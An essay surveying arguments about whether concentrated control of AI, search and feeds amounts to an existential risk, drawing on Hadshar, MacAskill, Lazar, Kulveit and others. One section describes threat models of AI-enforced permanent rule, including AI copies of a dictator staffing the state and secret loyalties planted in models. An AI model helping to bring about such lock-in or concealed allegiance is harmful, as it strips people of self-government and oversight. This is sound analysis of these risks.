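Rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, so workers can stop production with a general strike, and soldiers can end a regime by refusing to shoot. Once machines do all the work and the fighting, a strike can't stop production and protesters have no soldiers to win over. Hadshar concludes that people could have even less power to overturn such a regime than disenfranchised groups had in the past.

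A ruler's death has often led to a change of course. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

A ruler could also preserve a set of rules. In MacAskill's example, a dominant world power trains an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, then gives it authority over all military and police systems. Copies of the AI are stored in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. The enforcing systems may change as they learn, so the original AI periodically checks that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

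Foreign rivals are the remaining threat to permanent power. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had to compete with states that ran things differently and eventually did better. A sole world power would face neither conquest nor competition from other states. MacAskill thinks lock-in might be possible even with two powers, if they signed a treaty and built AI systems to enforce it indefinitely.

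These scenarios all require AI far more capable than today's. A company can already keep secrets or bias an assistant, but nobody has automated a whole economy or army, or built an AI that could faithfully apply a constitution for centuries. MacAskill assumes it is at least reasonably likely that AI able to match people at most tasks will arrive within our lifetimes and lead to explosive technological development. He is not confident that the events he describes will happen. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she spoke. In that case, she would expect a more moderate concentration of power, within the range of historical precedent.

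The lock-in argument also depends little on control of information. A ruler with a loyal robot army can ignore public opinion. MacAskill thinks the population would probably support such a regime anyway, because its rulers could design the AI systems, and perhaps eventually the people, in the next generation. Control of information matters more earlier, while workers, voters and soldiers could still stop the concentration of power if they understood what was happening.

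Whether the outcome would be existential depends partly on how long it lasted. Hadshar is sceptical of claims about "forever", but thinks extreme power concentration would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years. Even permanent rule would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of the future's potential value. Hadshar is unconvinced by the argument that a secure ruler might be generous and would have less reason to torture dissidents, because the kind of person who seizes power may well have other bad traits, and nobody could hold such a ruler to a promise. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, note that people abolished slavery and won votes for women by changing existing power structures. A regime that nobody could change might therefore make its moral mistakes permanent, even if its rulers meant well.

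### Losing influence without a plot

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. As AI replaces people in these systems, this dependence weakens, and voting and consumer choice become less effective.

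Culture has always needed people to create ideas, pass them on and care about them. This limits how far culture can drift from what people want or can live with. If AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and increasingly respond to each other's output, ideas may spread for reasons that have little to do with human welfare. This could happen without any owner choosing a message, as long as many systems compete for attention and get better at exploiting human weaknesses.

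A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and write and apply the law. If AI did these jobs or generated the revenue, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens content. Its security forces would no longer include people who might refuse an order, and its laws could become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might be very efficient but give its citizens little influence.

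The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend more to influence politics and culture, and people used to AI in their private lives might be less willing to restrict it at work or in government. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, so they class it as an existential risk.

Gatekeepers are less central to this account than to the Apex story, since a hundred competing firms could cause the same drift. Hadshar sees a large overlap between the two problems and thinks it matters little whether people or AI systems end up in charge. But some remedies would help with only one problem. For example, auditing a model for secret loyalties could prevent a coup but not a drift that nobody planned. Making AI companies more transparent would help with both.

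Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, contain only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. He thinks major conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives, simply because people expect its arrival. He does not show that such resistance would succeed, and the conflict could itself be very destructive. But his objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power gradually and without a struggle. Anyone who still expects that outcome needs to explain why people would fail to organise, and epistemic interference is one possible explanation.

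### Concentrating or dispersing AI

Concentration might also reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitor to race against, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. If only one organisation had the most capable AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons. Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce these dangers without a monopoly. She adds that the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. She is unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

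An example with invented numbers shows how finely balanced this could be. Suppose that with several developers there is a 6% chance that racing or misuse causes an existential catastrophe, and a 2% chance that a small group takes permanent and ruinous control. With one developer, the chances are 3% and 4%. If only one of these disasters can happen, the totals are

several developers: 6% + 2% = 8%

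one developer: 3% + 4% = 7%.

The single developer looks slightly safer. But if the struggle to become that developer adds two percentage points of risk, its total rises to 9% and it looks less safe.

This trade-off concerns access to the most capable AI and applies only weakly to the control of search engines and feeds, because splitting up a social network would not make it noticeably easier to build a weapon. A government could therefore reasonably restrict access to the most dangerous AI systems while trying to keep the public's sources of information as varied as possible.

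Power might also stay dispersed by default. AI could be less persuasive than people fear, or less able to speed up its own development, so that no company got far ahead. Existing laws might be enough to share out the gains. People who are already powerful would fight to keep their position, and anyone planning a coup might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. Hadshar accepts that extreme concentration is far from certain, but she doubts that checks designed for a world of human labour would keep up with vast numbers of AI workers. The people best placed to resist might also be distracted by a war or by losing their jobs, or might accept a share of the profits.

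The researcher at EuroSafeAI argues that having many AI developers would not solve the problem. Automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital whichever company won, and even models that anyone can download need hardware from a few suppliers to run at scale. This argument applies better to economic power than to control of information, since hardware suppliers have little control over an assistant's answers.

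Attempts to restrain companies could give governments too much power. Officials who supervise an AI company gain influence over its systems and could abuse that influence. Similarly, a law that lets officials correct a gatekeeper's bias could also let them impose their own. In Hadshar's example, a well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its models if a government used them to seize power, but an audit for secret loyalties would remove that option.

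In response, Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have very good AI, so that the executive is not the only branch of government with it. She also wants government AI to follow the law even when an official orders otherwise, and she favours public tools for checking facts and forecasting events. But she concedes that some tools of this kind could also help people plan a coup, because anything that helps citizens coordinate could help plotters do the same.

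## The view that the loss of self-government is itself the catastrophe

A few firms could control what a country reads without causing a pandemic, a war or a coup. Some philosophers and political scientists think the country would still have lost something very important, because its people would no longer govern themselves. On this view, the harm is complete once people can no longer work out together what they want and make their institutions act on it.

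*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls such harms threats to collective self-determination and distinguishes them from existential risks. It argues that today's AI could cause these harms even if every system did what its developers and users intended. Wihbey's *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024) suggests that the most plausible danger from AI is a slow loss of independent public knowledge rather than an existential disaster. So neither paper claims that losing self-government would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense, a claim that needs further premises.

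### What deliberation requires

Most voters know little about politics. Wihbey quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who called the data on this "merciless and brutal". If self-government required well-informed voters, no country would ever have had it. Many theorists, including John Dewey in the 1920s, have answered that democracy depends less on what each citizen knows than on whether citizens can reason with one another. For that they need some shared facts, access to rival views and a chance to be heard, all of which a gatekeeper can damage.

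When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in public. An assistant answers each person in private, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that there is no common forum for contesting a bias that runs through millions of conversations. An assistant could tell tenants that Proposition 33 would lower their rent and tell landlords that it would hardly affect them, and the two groups would have little reason to compare answers.

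Access to rival views matters partly because it keeps people from all making the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Real voters were never fully independent, since they watch the same news, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think assistants could make their errors more correlated than television did, because people consult them throughout the day about work, personal decisions and much else.

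Assistants could instead reinforce whatever each user already thinks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether convergence or reinforcement will dominate. Either would leave people less exposed to serious disagreement.

Posting online takes little effort, so the scarce resource is other people's attention. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, measures amplification on a scale from zero, where a post is on nobody's shortlist of things to see, to one, where it is at the top of everybody's. Someone whose posts stay near zero may be completely free to speak but have almost no audience. Lazar thinks that theories of free speech offer little guidance on how platforms should distribute attention, and he calls for a theory of "communicative justice"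 to provide it.

Some of the damage to public debate comes from people who are not gatekeepers. In January 2024, callers used robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters without needing a search engine or a feed. Still, as false or worthless material increases, people depend more on whoever sorts it for them.

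### Power that a firm need not use

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. He called this domination. A slave with a kind master, for example, may live much as a free person does, but only while the master stays kind. Under this theory, a dominant firm's users may still have a complaint even if the firm ranks content fairly and its assistant is honest.

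A firm has this kind of power over citizens if it could silently reshape what they see without having to answer for it. Its good behaviour does not remove the power, because its policy or owner could change tomorrow. The argument therefore requires no evidence that any firm has manipulated anyone. Only limits that the firm cannot lift by itself would protect its users.

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, explains that laws shape people's dealings from outside, while a platform shapes them from within because they take place through it. Go-betweens have always had some of this power, but someone like Iago, who uses it to destroy a marriage in *Othello*, can work on only a few people at a time. Language and custom shape whole societies, but nobody can change them at will. A platform's owner can reach many people and also change how the platform shapes their dealings. When Mark Zuckerberg decided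 that Facebook's feed should spread fewer politically polarising posts, he didn't need a vote from its users or the agreement of other shareholders. According to Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, he holds over 60% of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold over half of those at its parent company.

Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis to show that such power needs justification even when it involves no threats. Its residents spend most of their time online, where software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody can steal virtual property, and the software blocks any message that violates the designers' norms. The city doesn't need police, or even a duty to obey the law, because nobody can disobey. The residents could still reasonably ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules.

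Lazar argues that those who govern others must pursue justified ends, follow fair procedures and have authority that only the people they govern can give. He thinks the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's moderation, often look reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board's power comes from the company's decision to create it, so it lacks the authority to govern. He makes a similar point about Covid-19 contact tracing, for which Google and Apple chose a privacy-protecting design for their phones that could not support the tracing done by health workers. He accepts that the companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and public health, but doubts that they had the authority to make that choice.

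Unlike Pettit, Lazar objects to the risk of wrongful interference rather than the mere possibility. He thinks nobody could eliminate that possibility, or should try. If the possibility is what matters, a platform's users are unfree until the firm can no longer interfere at will, but if the risk matters, audits and rules that make abuse less likely already make users freer. Lazar also thinks that "domination" lumps together separate concerns about liberty, equality and collective self-determination. He even considers some platform power morally necessary, because someone has to stop users from abusing one another, and a platform is well placed to do it.

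Users can also leave, which weakens the comparison with a slave. A person who can easily switch to another search engine is less subject to the first one's power. But switching is hard for someone whose audience is all on one platform, and people who do not notice any interference have no reason to switch.

### Who decides who knows

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that a few companies have already taken control from the public over who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. They did this by collecting data about people's behaviour and using it to predict and influence what people do. She called this an "epistemic coup" in a 2021 essay for the New York Times, *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*. In her account, the coup begins when firms claim people's lives as raw material for data. A gap then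 opens between what people can know and what firms can know about them. Firms profit from spreading corrupt information, and in the end, private computer systems replace democratic government.

Zuboff adds an imbalance of knowledge to the domination argument. A platform may know which voters are undecided and what worries them, while the voters cannot find out why they are seeing a particular post. But Zuboff's word "coup" suggests a deliberate seizure of power, whereas Lazar more cautiously describes platforms as having so far reshaped society as a side effect of pursuing profit. The last stage of Zuboff's account is also a prediction, and the amount of data a firm holds is weak evidence of how far it can change anyone's mind.

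A firm whose owner has no political aims may still attract someone who does. *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (Mitra, 2025) describes search and recommendation systems as sites of political struggle. People who want to organise against oppression need them to build shared understanding, and those in power want them for censorship and propaganda. Mitra and colleagues argue that these systems are therefore targets for authoritarian capture, and cite government orders and the behaviour of Grok. They think the danger is growing as democracies weaken, large technology companies align themselves with authoritarian politicians, and AI becomes more persuasive. This supports the domination argument, since whoever captures a firm acquires the power that its previous owner chose not to use.

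Their alternative draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised schools for treating students as containers for teachers to fill with knowledge. Mitra and colleagues see a similar division between the technologists who build search tools and the people who can only use them. In what they call Freirean design, technologists deliberately leave a system unfinished so that communities, particularly marginalised ones, can build and change it themselves. To resist capture, they propose spreading out its infrastructure, management and funding so that a government or company has no single point to put pressure on. They also want ways around official blocking, and licences that require companies using the system to give something back.

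Mitra and colleagues do not think decentralisation is enough by itself. It can reproduce the hierarchies of the surrounding society, and a network may be decentralised in name only. It can also be hard to use. Many people who left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022 felt ill-equipped to choose among its many separately run servers. Communities would still have to remove material such as images of child abuse, and they acknowledge that the tools for doing this could also be used for censorship.

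Mitra and colleagues' proposal is also in some tension with the deliberative ideal. They reject neutrality between oppressors and oppressed, and worry that a European campaign for open web search could treat oppressive and emancipatory politics as equivalent by promoting diversity of views. But someone would have to decide which views were oppressive and which were emancipatory, and would become a gatekeeper by doing so. Mitra and colleagues want communities to make such decisions democratically, but leave the design of that process to future work.

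### Beliefs that come from an assistant

Self-government also requires that citizens' judgements be in some sense their own. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, examine how people might give this up without intending to. Suppose that a voter asks an assistant whether rent control is a good policy. For belief offloading to occur in the full sense, three things must happen:

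1. She adopts a belief at least partly because of how the assistant presented the matter.
2. She acts on the belief or reasons from it, for example when she votes.
3. The belief lasts beyond the conversation and continues to guide her in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues treat belief offloading as a matter of degree, so a belief that has not yet lasted can be an early case. They distinguish it from delegation. A voter who asks an assistant for the arguments on both sides and then makes up her own mind has delegated only the research. If she supports rent control mainly because the assistant's answers favour it, she has offloaded the belief.

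Many offloaded beliefs are harmless. They matter more when people do not realise where the beliefs came from, or when other beliefs depend on them. Someone who lets an assistant decide which news sources are reliable may then accept much of what those sources report without checking. The political stakes rise when millions rely on the same few models. Guingrich and colleagues add that even a minority of heavy users could influence others through ordinary social contact.

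Guingrich and colleagues offer definitions and a research agenda, but do not measure how often belief offloading happens. They describe the size and direction of its effects as open questions. People have always taken beliefs from priests, newspapers and friends, but Guingrich and colleagues argue that an assistant differs because it composes its own account of an issue and adapts it to the user in conversation. A well-read friend can do this too, but an assistant does it with millions of people.

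Researchers at Google, itself a gatekeeper, share some of these concerns. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe epistemic agency as the ability to change one's own or others' knowledge or beliefs in pursuit of a goal. A person exercises it by questioning her own beliefs or contributing to shared knowledge. They warn that badly designed AI could erode people's thinking skills, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. They also expect benefits, such as teaching adapted to each learner, which could make people better at judging for themselves.

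Belief offloading also makes it harder for the public to give meaningful consent to a gatekeeper's power. Wihbey observes that developers try to align AI with human values, but that if AI has already shaped those values, it is partly being aligned with itself. Similarly, a vote in favour of a platform's rules would carry less weight if the voters had formed their opinions of the platform by asking it.

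### From a grave wrong to an existential catastrophe

In *The Existential Threat from Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, argued that information warfare is an existential threat in its own right, and that a corrupted information environment also makes nuclear war and climate change more dangerous. He feared a global "information dystopia" in which people lose the respect for truth and reason that democratic government depends on. He was writing about hostile manipulation, not the power of technology firms. By "existential" he meant a threat to a civilisation built on Enlightenment values. The loss of that civilisation would meet Ord's definition only if neither it nor something equally good could ever return.

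To reach an existential catastrophe from concentrated control, the argument needs three premises:

1. Self-government is so important a part of humanity's potential that losing it would destroy most of that potential.
2. Concentrated control of information removes self-government.
3. The removal is permanent and worldwide.

Whether self-government matters that much depends on one's values. A world of healthy, prosperous people who had no say in how they lived would be missing something important, but many would hesitate to rank it with Ord's permanent dystopia. A defender could reply that people who govern themselves can notice and correct their moral mistakes, so losing self-government eventually endangers everything else. This reply makes the premise more plausible, but it relies partly on self-government's value as a protection against further disasters, and the view was supposed to hold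 even if no further disaster followed.

The premise that concentrated control removes self-government also faces another objection. The domination argument shows at most that firms have power over citizens, and it would apply to some firms today. If such power were enough to remove self-government, the loss would already have happened in countries where voters still dismiss governments and legislatures still regulate platforms. The premise holds only if control goes so far that elections no longer reflect what people would want if they had other sources of information. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn of something close to this, in which AI helps concentrate wealth and power until only "the façade of democracy" remains. Whether gatekeepers have anything like that much influence is an empirical question that the domination argument cannot settle.

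Permanence matters most to the argument, because it separates an existential catastrophe from a terrible loss that people later repair. History counts against the argument on this point. Most people who have ever lived had little say in their government, but many of their descendants gained a say. Some countries have also regained democracy after losing it to dictatorships that censored the press. Spain held free elections in 1977, after almost four decades under Franco, and Chile returned to elected government in 1990, after more than sixteen years under Pinochet.

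Corporate power has also been temporary. Michelotti notes that the colonial trading companies eventually collapsed and that the US government broke up Standard Oil. The Ford family, another of her examples, is an exception. It still controls about 40% of the votes at Ford while owning less than 2% of its stock. But this is lasting control of a company, which is much more limited than control of a society.

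These recoveries all took place before advanced AI, which, according to the lock-in argument, could remove the means by which people achieved them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to a related objection, that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet, by arguing that AI is advancing so fast that harm may build up before institutions can adjust. This is a good reason to expect more damage before a recovery, but it does not show that no recovery would come. Showing that the loss would be permanent requires the case for lock-in, which depends little on control of information.

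The loss would also have to be worldwide. Google has great influence over search in much of the world, but China has Baidu and Russia has Yandex, and these firms answer to rival governments. All three firms could come to serve unaccountable rulers, but each country would have to lose self-government, or fail to gain it, separately.

It is easier to argue that the loss could be catastrophic without being existential. If gatekeepers helped hollow out democracy in several large countries for a generation, hundreds of millions of people would lose their say over laws, wars and taxes, even if their grandchildren got it back. This could count as a global catastrophe in the broad sense that Beckstead's organisation used, though not under definitions based on death tolls.

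## The view that this is an ordinary market and political harm

Some critics of technology firms think that breaking up monopolies, limiting who can own news outlets and regulating lobbyists are still the right ways to deal with concentrated control of information, although the laws may need updating. Governments were using these tools long before anyone wrote about existential risk. Critics can hold this view and still think the harm is serious. Knox (2026), in *How Monopoly Fascism Rose Again*, argues that a generation of Americans learned from Nazi Germany that monopolies fuel fascism, and that the country needs to relearn this. On this view, the harm is ordinary because it comes from a familiar kind of private power, which a democratic state can take back.

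### What counts as harm in law

Suppose a parliament is debating a privacy bill that would cost a dominant search company a lot of money, and the company quietly ranks articles supporting the bill lower in its results. Many people would call this an abuse of power, but it is hard to say which law it would break.

Under competition law, harm usually means higher prices or worse products. Searching is free, so the company has not raised a price. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, traces the emphasis on price to the late 1970s, when the economist Aaron Director and the legal scholar Robert Bork argued successfully that American antitrust law protects consumers only by getting them the best current price. Kurz, an economist at Stanford, objects that this ignores how firms build up monopolies over time. Having a monopoly is legal in the United States unless the company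 also behaves anticompetitively, as Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 2004 Supreme Court opinion.

Regulators can act on quality too. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of buying up rivals and leaving its users with less privacy and more intrusive advertising. Skewed search results might count as worse quality, but a regulator would normally have to show that they harmed competition. The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for disadvantaging rival shopping services by favouring its own in search results. The same reasoning would not normally apply if Google demoted arguments for a privacy bill, because those arguments are not a rival business.

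Media plurality law comes closer to the problem because it treats control of the news by too few people as a harm, even if every outlet is cheap and accurate. In 2018 Britain's competition authority concluded that if 21st Century Fox took full control of Sky, the Murdoch family would have too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. But the authority could step in only because one company wanted to buy another. A search engine that grows by attracting users gives it no merger to review. Traditional plurality rules also count the owners of newspapers and broadcasters, so they can miss the influence of a search engine that links to twenty different owners but puts one side's articles first. Regulators could partly close this gap by measuring how much of people's news attention each company controls.

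Lobbying laws deal with undue or hidden influence over officials, mostly by making companies disclose their lobbying. According to Amnesty International's *Breaking Up with Big Tech* (2025), Meta spent over $24 million on lobbying in the United States in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple reported 1,235 high-level meetings in Brussels that year, compared with Amnesty's 96. A public register would list the search company's meetings about the privacy bill, but not the change to its rankings.

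Human rights law describes the harm best, since people have a right to seek and receive information and to hold opinions without manipulation. But human rights treaties bind states, so citizens mostly depend on their government to protect them from a company. The company may also have rights. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment can protect choices about what to include in a feed as a form of expression.

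The search company could therefore have a lawful monopoly, bribe nobody, register every lobbying meeting and still bury one side of a debate in its results. Newer laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act address part of this gap. People who consider the harm ordinary see the remaining gap as a reason to write better laws. In a ProMarket article, Makris and Lubinski argue that competition law itself allowed the largest technology companies to undermine competition and democracy.

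### Severe harm that critics do not call existential

Kurz argues that the danger starts with innovation. A race to develop a new technology usually produces one or a few winners, who protect their lead by updating their products, buying competitors and collecting patents. Potential rivals find it safer to cooperate with the leader than to fight it. Kurz measures market power by the share of corporate income that is monopoly profit. By his figures, it reached 31% in the first Gilded Age, from 1870 to 1914, and has reached about 25% in the second, which began in 1981.

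Companies turn this into political power through lobbying, campaign donations and control of communication. Kurz writes that X and Meta, each controlled by one billionaire, "can have decisive effects on any election". He supports this with no measurement, and it is a much bolder claim than his economic ones. His remedies are more conventional and include better data on monopoly profits and restraints on market power. Green (2026) reports in a Guardian interview, *‘Capitalism has to become more humane’*, that Kurz would also make platforms legally liable for misinformation.

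Amnesty attributes much worse harm to one gatekeeper, Facebook. In 2017, Myanmar's army was carrying out atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook was then the country's main source of news and its usual search engine, partly because Meta offered a version that did not use up mobile data. Amnesty found that Facebook's algorithms promoted posts inciting violence against the Rohingya, including some that called for their extermination. The company had just one Burmese-speaking moderator at the time. One Rohingya man told Amnesty he had reported hateful posts more than 100 times since 2014 and that nothing ever happened. Concentration made this worse because users had few other sources to contradict what they read. Meta denies that it designs its news feed to maximise engagement, and it "fundamentally disagreed" with similar findings by Amnesty about the war in Ethiopia's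 Tigray region.

Amnesty nevertheless calls the dominance of these companies "a pressing human rights issue" and wants governments to use competition law against them. It argues that governments should break up companies where necessary and require platforms to let users take their data elsewhere and contact people on other services, as they can with email. It also wants platforms to turn off personalised feeds by default, because smaller companies with the same business model could still promote hatred. In *Why Are Big Tech Companies a Threat to Human Rights?* (2025), Amnesty International USA accepts that competition laws are "not a silver bullet".

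*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's 2025 report on the AI industry, uses stronger language still. It describes "the unraveling of core social, political, and economic fabrics" as the foundation of what the industry's leaders want. Yet the mechanisms in the report are commercial. For example, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud companies, which earn money each time a chatbot answers a question. In 2025 Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The AI Now Institute lists influence over politics and media narratives, along with customer lock-in, as ways for large companies to strengthen their market position.

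Economic reasoning can even lead to an outcome that resembles extreme power concentration. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the fact that information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists and researchers have been able to earn a living partly because extracting the useful parts of their work took others some effort. As AI makes this easier, more of the gains go to whoever has the capital to exploit information on a large scale. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", one or a few actors would hold most financial, informational and market power. They propose that information producers bargain collectively with AI companies, as trade unions do over wages.

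This view also extends to newer products. In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

The work by Amnesty and Kurz shows that people can argue for breaking up a company, or rebuilding a whole market, without claiming that humanity's future is at stake. But it doesn't prove that the existential label is wrong. Amnesty campaigns on human rights and Kurz is an economist, so they had little reason to ask whether the harm could last forever.

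### Permanence and the missing step

Kurz's history supports the objection that the harm is not permanent. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 American firms merged into 157 conglomerates, and in almost every sector a monopolist came to dominate. Reformers under Theodore Roosevelt and later Franklin Roosevelt limited the monopolists' power, and a long period of shared growth followed. Kurz calls market power "permanent" in the sense that competition will not wear it down, but he thinks governments can limit it. He told Green that he expects another round of reform, though perhaps only after a depression or another crisis.

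The same history shows that such power can return. Kurz thinks the policies adopted from 1981 undid much of the earlier reform. The early reformers also did not depend on Standard Oil for their news. Ida Tarbell published her exposé of Standard Oil in a magazine that the company's founder, John D. Rockefeller, did not own. A gatekeeper could bury a story like hers more easily than an oil company could. Past recoveries show at most that a permanent loss is improbable, and they may not show even that if the lock-in argument is right.

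A second objection is that even very great influence may not lead to anything irreparable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each step towards any of them needs its own argument. They are writing about AI in general, not about search engines and feeds, but their sequence for disempowerment fits the present case:

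1. People transfer important decisions to AI systems.
2. They gradually lose meaningful influence over what happens.
3. They lose every realistic way of getting it back.
4. The loss becomes permanent.

Evidence that voters rely on an assistant, or that a feed can change their opinions, is relevant only to the first two steps. People may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who calls the harm existential has to explain why all of these would fail.

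An invented example shows how much depends on that explanation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a few firms come to control most of what people read. If they do, there is a 20% chance that this control makes elections meaningless in most of the world, and if that happens, a 5% chance that people never recover. The existential risk is then

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Proof that the firms already had such control would only double the result, to 1%. Raising the chance of no recovery from 5% to 50% would multiply the result by ten. Supporters of the label can reply that the chance of no recovery should be high, because firms that had misled the public would also control what it learned about how to recover. That may be right, but evidence of how much influence the firms have today cannot show that this control would prevent recovery.

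### Emergency powers

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which can justify measures that people would not otherwise accept. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply this idea to research on existential risk. They respond to Nathan Sears, who proposed "existential security" as a framework that would give dangers to all of humanity more political urgency. Hobson and Corry fear that it could instead erode normal politics and let the most powerful pass off their own interests as humanity's.

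They think moving from threats to risks makes this more likely. A threat is direct and close at hand, like an approaching army, whereas a risk is a condition that might make harm possible later. Once survival is at stake, there is no obvious limit to the conditions a government might try to control. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

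Hobson and Corry mention Seger's work on the spread of knowledge as one of the areas that researchers want to secure. They do not discuss censorship, but their argument would apply to it. A government that declared control of information a threat to survival could order platforms to remove whatever it called manipulation, or take over a search engine for the duration of an emergency. The government would then have the control over information that the policy was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

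However, calling a risk existential does not commit anyone to such measures. Hadshar, who worries about permanent rule by a few people, wants stronger legislatures, courts and journalism. Governments can also abuse ordinary powers. Knox recalls that Donald Trump, angry during his first term at critical coverage in the Washington Post, accused Amazon, founded by the paper's owner, of paying too little tax. And campaigners can use the language of emergency without mentioning existential risk. Amnesty International's French-language article *Démanteler les GAFAM* (2025) presents the companies' dominance as a "human rights emergency". The objection is therefore more useful as advice about remedies than as a reason to reject the label. Any new power over gatekeepers needs a time limit and independent courts to review its use, whatever people call the harm.

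### Whose idea of a good future

Calling an outcome existential requires a judgement about what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the standard definitions reflect the values of a small, unrepresentative group. They call these values a "techno-utopian approach", which favours a future of technologically enhanced "posthuman" beings, aims to maximise total well-being, and often prioritises the far future over people alive today.

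Under Bostrom's definition, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years, but without major technical progress, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree. Even among philosophers, only 23.6% in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism.

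Judgements about how much harm gatekeepers do depend on values. If one company controlled everything people read but sped up technological progress, a techno-utopian might see little damage to humanity's potential, while someone who put self-government first might see a ruined world. Cremer and Kemp propose separating research on extinction and global catastrophe from judgements about which kinds of society are good. Researchers could then study whether gatekeepers might cause a collapse without agreeing on how bad life under their control would be.

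Any ranking of harms relies on values, including the law's. Director and Bork made a value judgement when they put low prices first, as Kurz does when he puts democracy first. People don't have to be utilitarians to consider a permanent worldwide tyranny one of the worst things that could happen. Ord's definition refers only to humanity's long-term potential, so it leaves room for many ideas of what makes the future valuable, although Cremer and Kemp regard it as a more abstract version of Bostrom's. They want such questions decided more democratically, which would be hard to do well if the participants had learned about the options from the companies under discussion.

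### Competing for attention

Another worry is that talk of existential risk distracts from harm that is already happening. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many speculative claims but little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think this hinders regulation of the harm AI does now, and they ask whether some of the existential dangers are "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with real ones.

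The review by Bareis and colleagues was about AI that escapes human control, so it applies only partly to gatekeepers. Calling Google's control of search an existential risk draws attention to the power of a large company, which they think the field neglects. Some remedies would also address both political harm and catastrophic risk. For example, outside audits of an AI assistant could catch a bias towards one candidate next year and a secret loyalty to its maker later.

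In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They think that in this case concentration of power and the decline of the free press deserve more concern than a takeover by AI. They also warn against trying to prevent a catastrophe by restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power further. Readers who expect AI to transform society within a few years can still accept this warning, because it does not depend on the forecast.

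The word "existential" also stops being useful if it covers every grave political harm. People already apply it loosely. In an endorsement that Penguin Random House published for Kurz's 2026 book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, the economist Gabriel Zucman calls the struggle between oligarchy and democracy an "existential battle". Even Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the field's definitions, call the possibility that the field will recommend harmful policies an "existential risk". By that standard, a corrupt supreme court or a stolen election in any large country might qualify too, and the label would not help a government choose between them if it could tackle only one.

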